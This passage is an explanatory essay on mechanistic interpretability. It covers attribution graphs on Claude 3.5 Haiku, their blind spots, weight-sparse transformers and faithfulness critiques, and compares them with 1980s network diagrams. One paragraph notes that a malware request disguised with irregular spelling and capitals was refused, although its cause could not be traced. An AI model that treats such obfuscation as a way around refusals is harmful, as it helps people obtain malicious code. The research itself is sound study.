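Other pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, far more than the 200 to 300 edges at which people struggled in the path-finding experiment. The researchers explore the graphs in an interactive program, then combine related features by hand into "supernodes". In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers combine the three into one supernode. They tried automatic grouping, but no method handled all the kinds of group they needed. The simple diagrams in their publications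 therefore depend partly on human judgement.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or simply learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

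The graph suggests that it did both. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate a group the researchers labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. This group and the Texas features both activate "say Austin" features, which promote the answer. The Dallas features also have direct positive connections to "Austin".

The researchers tested this explanation on the original model. They chose the labels and groups in advance, then set each group's activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

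They then made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", to find the model's features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because random disruption would be unlikely to produce California's capital. The answer suggests that the model combined the new state with the request for a capital.

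The measured effects on other features are weaker evidence. The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important test.

### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

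One reason is that the method holds attention fixed. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" appears again later. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that the attention layer selected that token because "Aunt" came before it. In multiple-choice questions, the graph can show the model copying the letter "B" without showing how the model identified B as the correct answer.

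In July 2025, an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, described how to explain attention through interactions between features and add these explanations to the graphs. An OpenAI team later considered this progress, but noted that the explanations were usually not simple because the relevant information was spread over many attention heads.

Error nodes can also hide the cause of a model's response. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, with the wording disguised by irregular spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal.

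The graph also omits features that stay off, even if their inactivity matters. For example, the model has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names suppress. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these features are off. The researchers found them by comparing his name with an invented one, "Michael Batkin".

The most basic concern is that the features may produce the right activations in a different way from the original network. The graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions of a change's effects were fairly good one layer later, but the errors grew over later layers.

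Cross-layer transcoders can also make a calculation look shorter than it is. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer on a prompt about capitals, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder did not show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small artificial model whose true mechanism is known. The transcoder can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step effects that gives the same behaviour. Because this bias favours shortcuts, it casts more doubt on the direct connection from Dallas to Austin than on the route through Texas.

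A possible remedy is to use the original units. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that feed-forward units give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and used them to trace circuits. This avoids the question of whether a replacement works the same way as the original network. But a sparse description may still be hard to interpret, and Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoder features more interpretable than strongly active units.

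Other researchers have extended the graphs to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies them to models that process images and text, though human experts still derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses transcoders to trace circuits in an image generator. In all six comparisons, the transcoders matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features.

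### Why the graphs cover one prompt

The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so a program could in principle draw all the features and their connections at once. But many of these connections are misleading, because millions of features share the same residual stream, and two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied these weights in a one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a next token was the one to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight could only make predictions worse. A diagram that drew larger weights as thicker lines would have shown it as the thickest line from "IN".

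The researchers rewrote the model's 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They then removed the weights with the least effect on the model's predictions. Removing 70% raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, but still left about 50 million weights for a model with one layer.

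Better filtering would probably not make the diagram much sparser. In a random sample, almost half the weights improved the model's predictions on average, although many did so only slightly. Turner and colleagues think a much sparser diagram would need a different set of features.

### Networks trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a network to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). At each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

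The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they used a pruning program to search for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation. A node here is a single unit or channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

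One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works as follows:

1. In an early feed-forward layer, one unit is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first unit's signal as its key, so the final token takes its information from the opening mark.
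3. The head uses the second unit's signal as its value. The sign of this value tells the model which mark to produce.

The circuit's two units and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but only nine of them are used for this task. Some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, while others also respond to unrelated things.

A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two open brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40. The diagram therefore predicts that the model will close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two.

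The network made the predicted mistake even when the researchers ran all of it, without pruning. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is strong evidence for the circuit, because the diagram correctly predicted an error that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. The drawing is still simplified, as it omits other attention channels and units with another 1,217 connections.

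Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each one. More complex tasks would produce much larger diagrams.

The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Increasing the total size improves both circuit size and capability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers do not expect such models to reach the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

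They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary, dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and the team calls these results preliminary.

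### Whether small circuits describe the whole model

Finding a small circuit that performs a task does not prove that the full model uses it. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, but then tested the pruning program on a nonsense task. The correct next word was "is" if the sentence opened with a male name and "when" if it opened with a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

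In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned the model using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both names had the same gender, so they apparently used this method. The original model assigned the right answer an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have used a different one.

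Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori found that zeros usually gave smaller circuits but acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful ones. The criticism therefore applies less directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, and the bracket circuit also passed a test on the full model. Still, a small circuit with a low error needs such a test before anyone treats it as an explanation.

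In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero, without choosing a task, and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as after a particular word. The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere undid at most 25%. The rule also could not apply to more than half of the text.

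| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to pass. Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model had no short rule that passed reliably. Some of these weights have almost no effect on the output, but others may have several roles or one that is hard to describe.

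### Comparison with the drawings of the 1980s

The Hinton diagram of the 4-2-4 encoder contained all 38 of the network's weights and biases, so a reader could use it to calculate the network's output for any input. An attribution graph shows a small selection of millions of features on one prompt, with lines for their estimated effects. The graph for the Dallas prompt does not show how the model would answer the same question about Oakland, so Lindsey and colleagues had to make another graph to find the California features. In this respect, attribution graphs are closer to Tzeng and Ma's drawings, which also changed with the selected data.

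Weight-sparse circuits have more in common with the older diagrams. Their lines represent the network's own weights, which stay the same for every input. The quotation-mark circuit has fewer connections than the encoder, but it covers only the part of a much larger network that performs one task, whereas the encoder's diagram showed a whole network.

The new diagrams have labels for hidden nodes many layers from the input. In the 1980s, readers had to use a hidden unit's weights to work out what it did, which was practical mainly when the unit was connected directly to the input.
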